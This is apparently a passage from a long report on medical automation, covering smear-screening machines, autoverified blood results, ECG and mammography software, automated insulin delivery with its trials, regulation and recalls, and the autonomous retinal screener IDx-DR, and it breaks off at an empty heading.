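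The AutoPap trial covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. A later article, Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, reports that automated screening found 33 per cent more abnormalities, including two possible cancers that staff had missed.

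Much of this gain may have come from better rechecking. Suppose staff miss 20 abnormal slides in 10,000. A random recheck of 10 per cent will include about two. If the ranking puts half of the missed slides in the top 15 per cent, rechecking that group will include ten. The trial therefore supported the arrangement as a whole, but could not show that leaving a quarter of the slides unread was harmless in itself.

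### Releasing blood results automatically

Laboratories also gave software some independence over routine blood tests. An analyser measures a substance such as potassium, and until the 1990s a technologist usually looked over the result before sending it to the doctor. In automatic release, or "autoverification", software sends the result straight to the patient's record if it passes a set of rules. The software holds a result for a person to check if, for example:

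- the analyser reported a fault, or its latest quality-control sample gave a wrong reading;
- the value is dangerously high or low;
- the value has changed implausibly since the patient's last test, which may mean that someone has mixed up two samples;
- two results do not fit together. A very high potassium with a very low calcium, for instance, often means that the blood has touched an additive from the wrong tube.

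A potassium result of 4.2 millimoles per litre goes out at once if the patient's level was 4.0 the day before. A result of 6.8 could mean that the patient's heart is in danger, or only that red cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium, so a technologist has to investigate.

The laboratory's director approves the rules, and staff test them on past and invented results before relying on them. Many laboratories release well over half of their routine chemistry results this way. The software decides only whether a number is credible enough to send. A doctor still decides what the number means for the patient, although nobody in the laboratory may have seen it.

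### Heart traces that a doctor must read

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Researchers began programming computers to read these traces in the late 1950s, and by the 1980s many ECG machines printed a diagnosis within seconds. The programs measured the waves and applied written rules. For instance, if the main spike lasted 120 milliseconds or more, they reported a delay in the electrical signal's spread through the heart.

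Cardiologists could easily understand these rules, but the programs still gained no independence from doctors. In 2007 the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies recommended that a physician review every computer reading. Doctors had a financial interest in this recommendation, because US insurers paid them for each interpretation, but they also had good evidence for it.

In 1991 Willems and colleagues compared nine programs with eight cardiologists at reading heart traces from 1,220 people with diagnoses confirmed by other evidence. The typical program was right in 69.7 per cent of cases and the typical cardiologist in 76.3 per cent, though the best programs did almost as well as the cardiologists. The errors were concentrated in abnormal traces. In 2007 Shah and Rubin found that a program correctly identified about 95 per cent of normal rhythms but only about 54 per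 cent of other rhythms.

Human review did not catch all of these mistakes. Bogun and colleagues (2004) studied 1,085 patients whose computer reading reported atrial fibrillation. The reading was wrong for 382 of them. In 92 of those cases the doctor who had ordered the trace did not correct the error, and 39 patients received drugs they did not need, such as blood thinners.

A program might have been safer filing normal heart traces without a doctor's review than advising doctors on every trace. In 2017 Hughes and colleagues looked at 222 emergency-department traces that a computer had labelled normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 13 of them, but only one of these disagreements seemed likely to change the patient's immediate care. The result is encouraging, but with so few traces the true rate of important errors could still be as high as one in 50.

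An ECG program has a broader and less urgent task than an implanted defibrillator. It chooses among dozens of diagnoses, and the patient can usually wait for a doctor to check the result.

### PAPNET

PAPNET, from the US company Neuromedical Systems, used a neural network to find suspect cells in cervical smears, and the FDA approved it in 1995. According to CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, laboratories could use it only on smears that staff had already read as negative.

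*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* describes how the laboratory sent its slides to a central scanning site, where the network picked out the most suspicious cells. The site returned images of these cells on tape or CD-ROM, and a cytotechnologist viewed them on a monitor and decided whether to re-examine the slide.

PAPNET could find cancers that people had missed, but people still had to read every slide. It added shipping, scanning and a second human review after the laboratory's own reading. According to Oncology NEWS International, it added $30 to $40 to the price of a smear, compared with $8 to $12 for AutoPap. PAPNET's maker, Neuromedical Systems, went bankrupt in 1999.

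Price was probably not the only reason, because AutoPap's maker, NeoPath, struggled too. NeoPath merged with a competitor in the same year, but the merged company kept selling AutoPap, later as FocalPoint.

### A second reader for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography became far more common than either smear machine. A radiologist first reads the breast X-ray unaided. The software then marks areas that might be cancer, and the radiologist looks again and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Two people usually read each mammogram in Britain, but usually only one does in the United States, so CAD offered a cheap second opinion there.

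The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998. The supporting studies used selected sets of mammograms and showed that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but not that radiologists using it in ordinary clinics would find more cancers.

US radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) much more after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that they used it for less than 5 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they were using it for 74 per cent of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

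In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics started using CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare those clinics' results before and after. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009, which 271 radiologists read with or without CAD. Both teams used cancer registries to find out which women had cancer within a year.

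| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the fall in specificity was statistically significant but the rise in sensitivity was not. Biopsies rose by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The team estimated that for each extra cancer CAD found, doctors would call back 157 women and biopsy 15. The study could have missed a real benefit, because only 156 women had cancer in the period after the clinics adopted CAD and radiologists were new to the software.

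Lehman and colleagues had far more cases, and their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. CAD did not improve accuracy on any of their measures. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that may never become dangerous, with 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it.

Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). These radiologists detected 83.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 89.6 per cent without it. The researchers advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases.

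### Why the second reader added so little

The software produced many false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20 per cent, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal only about one extra cancer per 1,000 women and would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. Because radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark, they can easily dismiss one that shows a real cancer.

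A missing mark can also mislead radiologists, which is a form of automation bias. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if the software had not marked them.

Other studies were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet (2008) found CAD helped a single reader detect more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. The strongest evidence for CAD came from a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). For most of the women, two people read the mammograms independently, and one person also read them with CAD. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD found 198, but the single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9 per cent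 compared with 3.4 per cent.

The British trial had no comparison group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. British readers also had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, roughly ten times the US minimum, and may have been better at judging the software's marks. CAD could perhaps replace a second expert in a well-run programme, but the US studies provide little evidence that it improved ordinary practice.

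By 2015 computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Fenton, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, urged Congress to end Medicare payments for it. From 2017 US billing codes included CAD in the price of a mammogram, which ended the separate fee. Later breast-imaging AI based on deep learning is more accurate, so the results for CAD do not apply to it directly.

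### The Manchester smear trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a British trial of cervical smears, tested a machine both as a guide for human readers and as a reader on its own. The trial collected samples from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Staff read 48,271 of the slides twice, once by searching the whole slide and once with a machine's guidance. Depending on the system, the machine showed them 10 or 22 fields of view, and they searched the rest of the slide only if one of those looked abnormal.

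With the machine's guidance, staff could read 60 to 80 per cent more slides a day, but they detected 8 per cent fewer cases of precancerous change serious enough to treat. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown staff the abnormal cells but they had not recognised them. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists greater job satisfaction and less fatigue among the benefits of such systems, but the Manchester staff generally found guided reading more monotonous.

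FocalPoint, the successor to AutoPap, did better on the slides it handled alone. It marked 22 per cent of slides as needing no further review, and these contained only 3.1 per cent of the detected disease. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 22 per cent. If the laboratory had used the no-review option only for routine screening samples, it would have missed less than 1 per cent of the disease.

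Kitchener and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people checked 24,503 slides that the machine had marked for filing. They found abnormalities in 31, and the researchers estimated that 99.99 per cent of the filed slides were free of disease. That percentage is high partly because most women in screening have no disease and many of those with suspect slides did not return for follow-up tests. The Manchester figures are better evidence because they show how much of the disease the machine would have missed.

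So adding a human reader was not necessarily safer. The machine did well alone because its task was easier than that of the people it guided. It could file only the slides that looked most clearly normal and leave every doubtful one to them. Laboratories could also exclude high-risk samples from automated reading and recheck some of the machine's work, and most women would have another smear within three to five years. ChestLink later used a similar division of labour for chest X-rays.

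Kitchener and colleagues recommended against guided reading but thought automatic filing deserved further consideration. In July 2011 a British supplier announced that the national screening programme had approved automatic filing, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011). By 2020 England was screening women first for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Laboratories now examine cells only from women who test positive, which leaves far fewer normal slides for a machine to file.

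## Automated insulin delivery, 2006 to 2026

The FDA let Sedasys give its sedative only while a trained person watched the patient. Automated insulin systems give another potentially lethal drug to people at home, including sleeping children, with no clinician present.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Without it, glucose rises, and within hours the blood can start to become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis). Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death within hours.

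Insulin from a syringe or pump acts slowly. It starts to work after about 15 minutes, peaks after an hour or two and takes about five hours to wear off. Someone who takes a dose for high glucose may see little change half an hour later, take a second dose, and collapse once both are working. People with type 1 diabetes make these dosing decisions at every meal, around exercise and before bed, often a dozen times a day.

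Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and they call the share of the day a patient spends there "time in range". They also measure glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over two or three months. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022) point out in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* that only about 20 per cent of US patients meet the usual goal of less than 7 per cent.

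### How a controller chooses a dose

An automated system has three parts. A sensor with a thin filament under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. A pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals and corrections. Software in the pump or on a phone, called the controller, uses the sensor's readings to control the pump.

One widely used controller is Control-IQ, from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes how it recalculates every five minutes, using a prediction of glucose half an hour ahead. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* gives its standard thresholds:

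| Predicted glucose in 30 minutes | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases basal insulin |
| Above 180 | May also give a correction bolus |

Suppose the sensor reads 190 mg/dL and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute. One unit of insulin eventually lowers this wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. In simplified form, the calculation runs like this:

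1. At the current trend, glucose would reach 190 + 30 = 220 in half an hour.
2. About a fifth of the active unit will take effect by then, lowering the prediction by 10, to 210.
3. Control-IQ aims its corrections at 110. Lowering glucose from 210 to 110 would take 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units.
4. The earlier dose will still have 0.8 units left to act, so the wearer needs another 1.2 units.
5. The controller delivers only 60 per cent of that, or 0.72 units.

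It then has to wait an hour before giving another automatic correction, although it can keep adjusting the basal rate. No automatic correction can exceed 6 units.

If nothing else changes, the 0.72 new units and the 0.8 old ones will lower glucose by 76, to 134. The controller is designed to stop short of its target because the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. If the sensor were reading 80 too high throughout, the wearer's real glucose would fall to 54, which is dangerously low. The controller would still read 134 and keep giving basal insulin at the normal rate.

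A nurse or an experienced wearer can follow these rules, so the controller is fairly easy to understand, though its real prediction model is more complicated. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, wearers can also change the basal rates and the assumed effect of a unit of insulin, but Control-IQ always assumes that insulin stays active for five hours. Some wearers enter carbohydrates they have not eaten to get more insulin than a controller would otherwise give.

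*The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns that the Control-IQ software does not recognise when someone has eaten sugar to treat low blood glucose. It may respond to the resulting rise with more insulin and cause another low. If the sensor signal disappears for 20 minutes, the controller stops adjusting insulin delivery and the pump returns to its preset rates (open-loop control).

### From stopping insulin to choosing every dose

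JDRF, a charity that funds research on type 1 diabetes, had promoted automated insulin delivery for a decade when the US approved the first system that could raise as well as lower the insulin supply (JDRF, 2016). Regulators had first allowed machines only to lower the supply, which is less dangerous than raising it. A pump that wrongly stops insulin for an hour or two usually causes a moderate rise in glucose, while a large unneeded dose can kill.

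The ASPIRE In-Home trial tested a pump that stopped insulin when glucose fell to 70 mg/dL. The pump stayed off for up to two hours if the wearer, who might be asleep, did not respond. Endocrine Today (2013) reported that the investigators randomly assigned 247 patients, all with a record of low glucose at night, to pumps with or without this feature. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) found in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* that after three months the feature had reduced night-time lows, measured by their combined depth and length, by nearly 40 per cent without changing glycated haemoglobin. Four patients had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the comparison group.

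In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G as the first hybrid closed loop. It could increase basal insulin as well as cut it, but wearers still had to count the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm any correction bolus. The supporting trial had no comparison group. Its 123 participants wore the system for two weeks with automation off, then for three months with it on. The FDA reported no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Time in range rose from about 67 to 72 per cent, and according to diaTribe's *The FDA Approves Medtronic’s MiniMed 670G Hybrid Closed Loop System*, time below 70 mg/dL fell by 44 per cent. Four-fifths of the participants chose to keep the device. People often take better care of themselves during a trial, so some of the improvement may not have come from the machine.

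Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) included a comparison group, which the 670G trial had lacked. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to either Control-IQ, which can give correction boluses unattended, or an unlinked sensor and pump. Over six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71 per cent of the time in range and the other group 59 per cent. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, even though its average glucose was lower.

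The benefit was largest just before dawn. At 5 a.m. the typical Control-IQ user's glucose was in range 89 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent in the other group. The controller works best during sleep, partly because the wearer isn't eating and partly because its glucose target is lower late in the night.

Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but one Control-IQ user had ketoacidosis. The trial also exposed a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an unwanted bolus when delivery restarted. In March 2019 the investigators switched 33 participants to open-loop control for up to four weeks, until the company could send corrected software to their homes. The participants were unusually well equipped to manage such problems, since about 40 per cent had an advanced degree and their diabetes was already better controlled than most patients'.

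The bionic pancreas, from the US company Beta Bionics, automated more of the work. A clinic enters only the patient's body weight, and the software works out the rest from the glucose readings. At meals the wearer announces whether the food is "usual for me", "more" or "less". The device then delivers about three-quarters of its estimated dose, and the wearer cannot change the amount.

Russell and colleagues tested the bionic pancreas for 13 weeks in 326 people aged 6 to 79. Of these, 219 used the device, and the other 107 kept their usual insulin treatment and had a glucose sensor. Nearly a third of the comparison group already used a hybrid closed loop, which made an improvement harder to show. The bionic pancreas still raised the time glucose spent in the target range to 65 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the other group, and lowered glycated haemoglobin by half a percentage point.

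The results for severe hypoglycaemia are less reassuring, with 10 cases among bionic pancreas users and 3 in the comparison group, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 people per year. If the device made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten, so the trial neither showed nor ruled out an added danger.

| Trial | What the machine could do alone | Comparison group | Time in range | Severe hypoglycaemia |
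|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE In-Home, 2013 | Stop insulin | Yes | Not a main outcome | 0 with automation, 4 without |
| MiniMed 670G, 2016 | Raise and lower basal insulin | No | 67% before, 72% after | None |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019 | Also give corrections | Yes | 71% v 59% | None |
| Russell and colleagues, 2022 | Choose all doses after a meal announcement | Yes | 65% v 54% | 10 among 219, 3 among 107 |

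Bionic pancreas users also had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, compared with 2 in the other group. This difference is misleading because nearly all the episodes were caused by failures of the tube that carries insulin under the skin, which the investigators counted only in people using the device. Overall, bionic pancreas users spent less time with high glucose. But even a controller that calculates doses well cannot deliver insulin through a blocked tube. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, describes a further 13 weeks in which 90 people from the comparison group switched to the bionic pancreas. One child developed ketoacidosis after the tube failed.

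### Different risk classes in America and Europe

The FDA had approved the 670G as a single high-risk system with its own sensor, pump and software. A company that wanted to replace one part might need approval for the new combination. To make the parts interchangeable, the agency created a separate category for each. According to MedTech Dive, it authorized a sensor from the US company Dexcom in March 2018, Tandem's pump in February 2019, and the Control-IQ software that December.

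All three went through the De Novo route. The FDA decided on Control-IQ five months after receiving the application, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN190034*. The trade magazine MPO (2020) reported that the special controls for the new class cover reliability, communication with other devices, cybersecurity and clinical data. FDA official Tim Stenzel said that similar controllers developed later could use the 510(k) route, according to the agency's press release, quoted in Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019).

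Control-IQ was put in a lower risk class than the 670G even though it acted more independently. The 670G, in Class III, could adjust only basal insulin, while Control-IQ, in Class II, could also give boluses unattended. By 2019 the FDA had better evidence and could specify what a safe controller needed. Classifying the components separately also created a new problem, because a wearer might now have a sensor, a pump and a controller from three companies, each of which could blame the others for a wrong dose.

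The European Union's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, puts closed-loop systems in Class III, its highest risk class. This class includes any treatment device whose own diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, such as an automated external defibrillator. The maker needs full technical documentation and clinical evidence for the particular device, and an independent inspection body has to review both.

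Europe classifies automated insulin delivery systems partly by how independently they act, while the FDA asks what rules would make them reasonably safe. The European classification has not kept them off the market. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a review of their use in Europe in early 2023, lists Control-IQ as approved there for people aged six and over, as in the United States.

### Systems that patients built

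Some patients used closed loops before any regulator had approved one. In 2013 people with diabetes began organising online under the slogan "We Are Not Waiting". One of them, Dana Lewis, built a system with her partner Scott Leibrand, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS. Others wrote phone apps called Loop and AndroidAPS. Distributing a finished device would have required approval, so the developers shared code and instructions, and each user assembled a system at home.

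Many early builders used old Medtronic pumps with a security flaw that let another device send them commands. In 2019 the FDA warned that a nearby attacker could use the same flaw to change how much insulin a pump delivered.

The home-built systems worked well for the people who chose them. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed about 560 users for six months, and their average time in range rose from 67 to 73 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people willing to build their own medical device are probably more skilled and motivated than most patients.

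In 2022 Burnside and colleagues reported stronger evidence from a randomised trial of 97 people in New Zealand. Some used a version of AndroidAPS, an open-source system, with a commercial pump, and the others used an ordinary pump and sensor. After 24 weeks, the open-source group spent 14 percentage points more of their time in the target glucose range, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. However, the trial tested the algorithm under professional supervision, so it provides less evidence about the risks of assembling and updating a system alone.

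*Artificial Pancreas Implantables* (James, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on those risks. A patient who builds a system takes on the manufacturer's jobs, such as checking updates and investigating faults, but has no duty to report failures. A small mistake in the settings or a late update can then become a safety problem. Doctors may have to treat the consequences without knowing which software version the patient is running.

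Professional bodies have responded to unapproved systems with compromises. According to James and colleagues, the Australian Diabetes Society separates clinical care from technical support, and Diabetes Canada steers patients towards approved products. A British consensus statement says clinicians have an ethical duty to support patients who use unapproved systems. The charity Breakthrough T1D UK says clinicians can give that support without taking responsibility for the technology.

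In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on the algorithm that users had written. Tidepool, a US non-profit, showed that the app was substantially equivalent to Control-IQ and took responsibility for its design, updates and safety reports. Most of the code remained open, although Tidepool was likely to hide the parts that give access to partner companies' devices.

James and colleagues conclude that the problem with home-built systems is less the open code than the lack of an organisation accountable for it. Tidepool's algorithm was cleared despite its home-built origins, which supports their conclusion. But Tidepool also supplied documentation, controlled versions and evidence, so accountability was only part of what changed.

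### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Several recalls involved the controller itself. In February 2025 Tandem found that its Control-IQ+ software could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor signal. This could make the pump give too much or too little insulin, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The company telephoned affected customers and told them to turn off the automation immediately. The recall record for its small Mobi pump lists only 85 units. A recall that August covered 122,958 pumps because another software defect could trigger an unexpected correction bolus, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

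Other faults stopped insulin delivery. A speaker problem in Tandem's t:slim X2 pump could trigger an error that ended delivery, and ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) counted 700 reports of high glucose or medical treatment, including 59 injuries. Software in Tandem's Mobi pump falsely detected a motor failure and stopped the insulin, and MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries.

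A more damaging false alarm led to a Mobi recall in November 2026. The pump could falsely detect a blocked tube, and it then suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

Many machines can sensibly stop when something seems wrong, and stopping was the first thing regulators let an insulin pump do unattended. But a pause is safe only if it is short, because pump users have no long-acting insulin in their bodies and can develop ketoacidosis if the pump stays off for several hours. Stopping therefore protects a person only if someone is ready to take over, as with a fail-passive autopilot.

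Sensors can do harm even when the pump and controller work as designed. In November 2025 the US company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the wearer's true glucose. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that Abbott traced the problem to one production line and that about three million affected sensors were distributed in the United States. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. All the deaths occurred outside the United States.

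A falsely low reading can lead a controller to withhold insulin the wearer needs, or lead someone who doses by hand to skip an injection or eat unnecessary sugar. The FDA did not report how many of the injured people used closed loops, so these figures cannot show whether automation made the faulty sensors more or less dangerous. A falsely high reading is more urgent because it can cause an insulin overdose. Abbott had recalled some Libre 3 sensors for that fault in 2024, after two reported injuries, according to Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024).

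These counts, like the infusion pump reports, are hard to turn into a rate of harm. Manual treatment is dangerous too. Russell and colleagues cite a US registry in which people with type 1 diabetes had 24.1 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 people per year, a higher rate than in either group of their trial.

### Removing the meal announcement

Meals remain the hardest part to automate. Glucose can start rising within 15 minutes of a meal, but insulin given at that point will not have its full effect for an hour or more. A controller that detects meals only from this rise therefore responds late, and if it compensates with a large dose, it may cause low glucose afterwards. A simple announcement from the wearer lets the controller respond earlier.

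Automating insulin delivery is easier when food arrives steadily or the body still makes some insulin. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* reports a trial in hospital patients fed through a tube or a vein. A system without meal announcements kept their glucose in the target range for 73 per cent of the night, compared with 43 per cent under usual care. The trial had only 42 patients, and its target range, about 100 to 180 mg/dL, was narrower than usual.

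*Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* tested a similar approach at home in people whose bodies usually still make some insulin. The 26 participants used the automated system and their usual treatment in random order. Their glucose was in the target range about two-thirds of the time with the system and one-third without it, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. The equipment failed six times during the automated periods, without harming anyone.

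Researchers have also used neural networks to set insulin doses. In 2024 Kovatchev and colleagues tested one that they had trained to imitate an existing controller. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each system under supervision for less than a day. Their blood glucose was in the target range 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computing, so it could run on a small pump.

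The network is harder to interpret than written rules, but it does not change after training, and its only output is an insulin dose. Engineers can compare that output with the original controller's in millions of simulated cases, and ordinary software can cap the dose. These checks are useful because the task is narrow.

### The wearer as supervisor

The wearer of an insulin controller usually supervises it, or a parent does if the wearer is a child. Wearers get an alarm when glucose is too high or low or the equipment fails, and they can switch the automation off. They also suffer the consequences of a wrong dose, so they have a strong reason to pay attention.

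Insulin automation was easier to accept because controllers took over work that patients had been doing unpaid, including in the middle of the night, whereas Sedasys threatened anaesthesiologists' fees. Patients' organisations pressed for approval, and some patients went ahead without it. Most wearers had also chosen their own doses for years, so they could often recognise a strange one. Software from the US company UpDoc gives patients insulin instructions but leaves the injection to them, while a closed-loop system can give hundreds of small doses before its wearer looks at the screen.

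Supervision depends on an alarm that works and someone who can respond to it. Dexcom had to correct its phone apps because they did not warn users when a sensor failed unexpectedly (FDA, *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction*). A sleeping wearer may miss even a working alarm, and severe hypoglycaemia can leave a person too confused to act on one. Switching the pump off is not enough by itself, because the wearer still needs insulin. FDA tells wearers who get the Mobi pump's false motor alarm to change to a backup method and keep checking their glucose (*Insulin Pump Correction*).

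When a wearer goes into hospital, staff have to decide who will supervise the machine. James and colleagues explain that a patient usually has to be stable and able to manage the system to keep using it. If the patient is too ill, staff may switch to hospital-controlled insulin, and doctors and nurses then make the dosing decisions that the controller made at home.

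## AI that diagnoses without a doctor, 2018 to 2026

Diabetes can also damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms at first, and treatment works best before the patient notices any. Doctors recommend regular eye exams, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes keep to the schedule.

On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks retinal images for diabetic retinopathy at an ordinary doctor's surgery, without an eye specialist looking at them. Its maker, the Iowa company IDx, later renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and the product LumineticsCore. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

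IDx-DR had forerunners. AutoPap had been selecting some cervical smears to be filed without human review since 1998, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* notes that Scotland's eye-screening programme adopted automated triage in 2011. Unlike AutoPap, which sorted slides for a laboratory, IDx-DR gives the clinic a diagnosis while the patient is there.

### How IDx-DR reads a retina

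A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The software first checks that the images show the right area and have acceptable focus, colour and exposure. In the trial that led to authorisation, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. If the images were still too poor, the software gave no diagnosis.

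When the images are good enough, separate detectors search them for signs of disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), bleeding, and fatty deposits called exudates. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from examples. The developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another machine-learning algorithm combines the detectors' outputs, and a preset threshold determines which of two results the program gives. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the program recommends either referring the patient to an eye-care professional or testing again in 12 months.

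IDx-DR is easier to understand than a single network that goes straight from photograph to diagnosis. It has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors have used for more than a century, and engineers can test each detector on its own. But the program learned from data how to combine the signs, and the clinic sees only the result.

### The trial in primary care

In 2017 investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten US primary care practices. The staff who operated the program had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each participant's retinas. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the program's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company held the software and the results until it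 ended.

The program and the experts both reached a result for 819 participants. The program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the planned statistical adjustments, Abràmoff and colleagues put its sensitivity at 87.2 per cent and its specificity at 90.7 per cent.

Both figures beat the targets agreed with the FDA, which were 85 and 82.5 per cent. The margin for sensitivity was thin, though, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent or less. Forty participants also lacked a complete grading from the experts. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

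The program did better on dangerous cases. It detected all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had detected only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, measured on the same grading scale. This suggests that the program is more sensitive than many specialists, but the trial did not test both on the same patients. The trial also shows how much accuracy can fall outside the laboratory. An almost identical version had scored 97 per cent on stored images, which were taken by better photographers and judged against a less demanding reference standard.

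The program was designed to find only diabetic eye disease, whereas a human specialist may also notice other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the program, working as intended, did not refer six of them.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 patients

The investigators had recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes so that the trial would include enough cases of disease. Of the 500 analysed participants who joined without this targeting, 97 (about one in five) had more than mild disease. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, first at that prevalence and then at half of it.

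| Result | 20% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 174 | 87 |
| Missed | 26 | 13 |
| Wrongly referred | 74 | 84 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 816 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 70% | 51% |
| Share of cleared patients who have the disease | 3.5% | 1.6% |

A patient referred by mistake has an unnecessary eye examination but should not receive unnecessary treatment, because a specialist examines everyone who is referred. A patient whose disease is missed should be tested again a year later. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the second test will often catch it in time. A repeat test helps less if the program missed the disease for a reason that will recur, such as lesions outside the camera's view.

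In the trial, the program could not read the photographs of 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. Patients without a result therefore need separate attention, because a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss many cases.

### Authorisation, payment and liability

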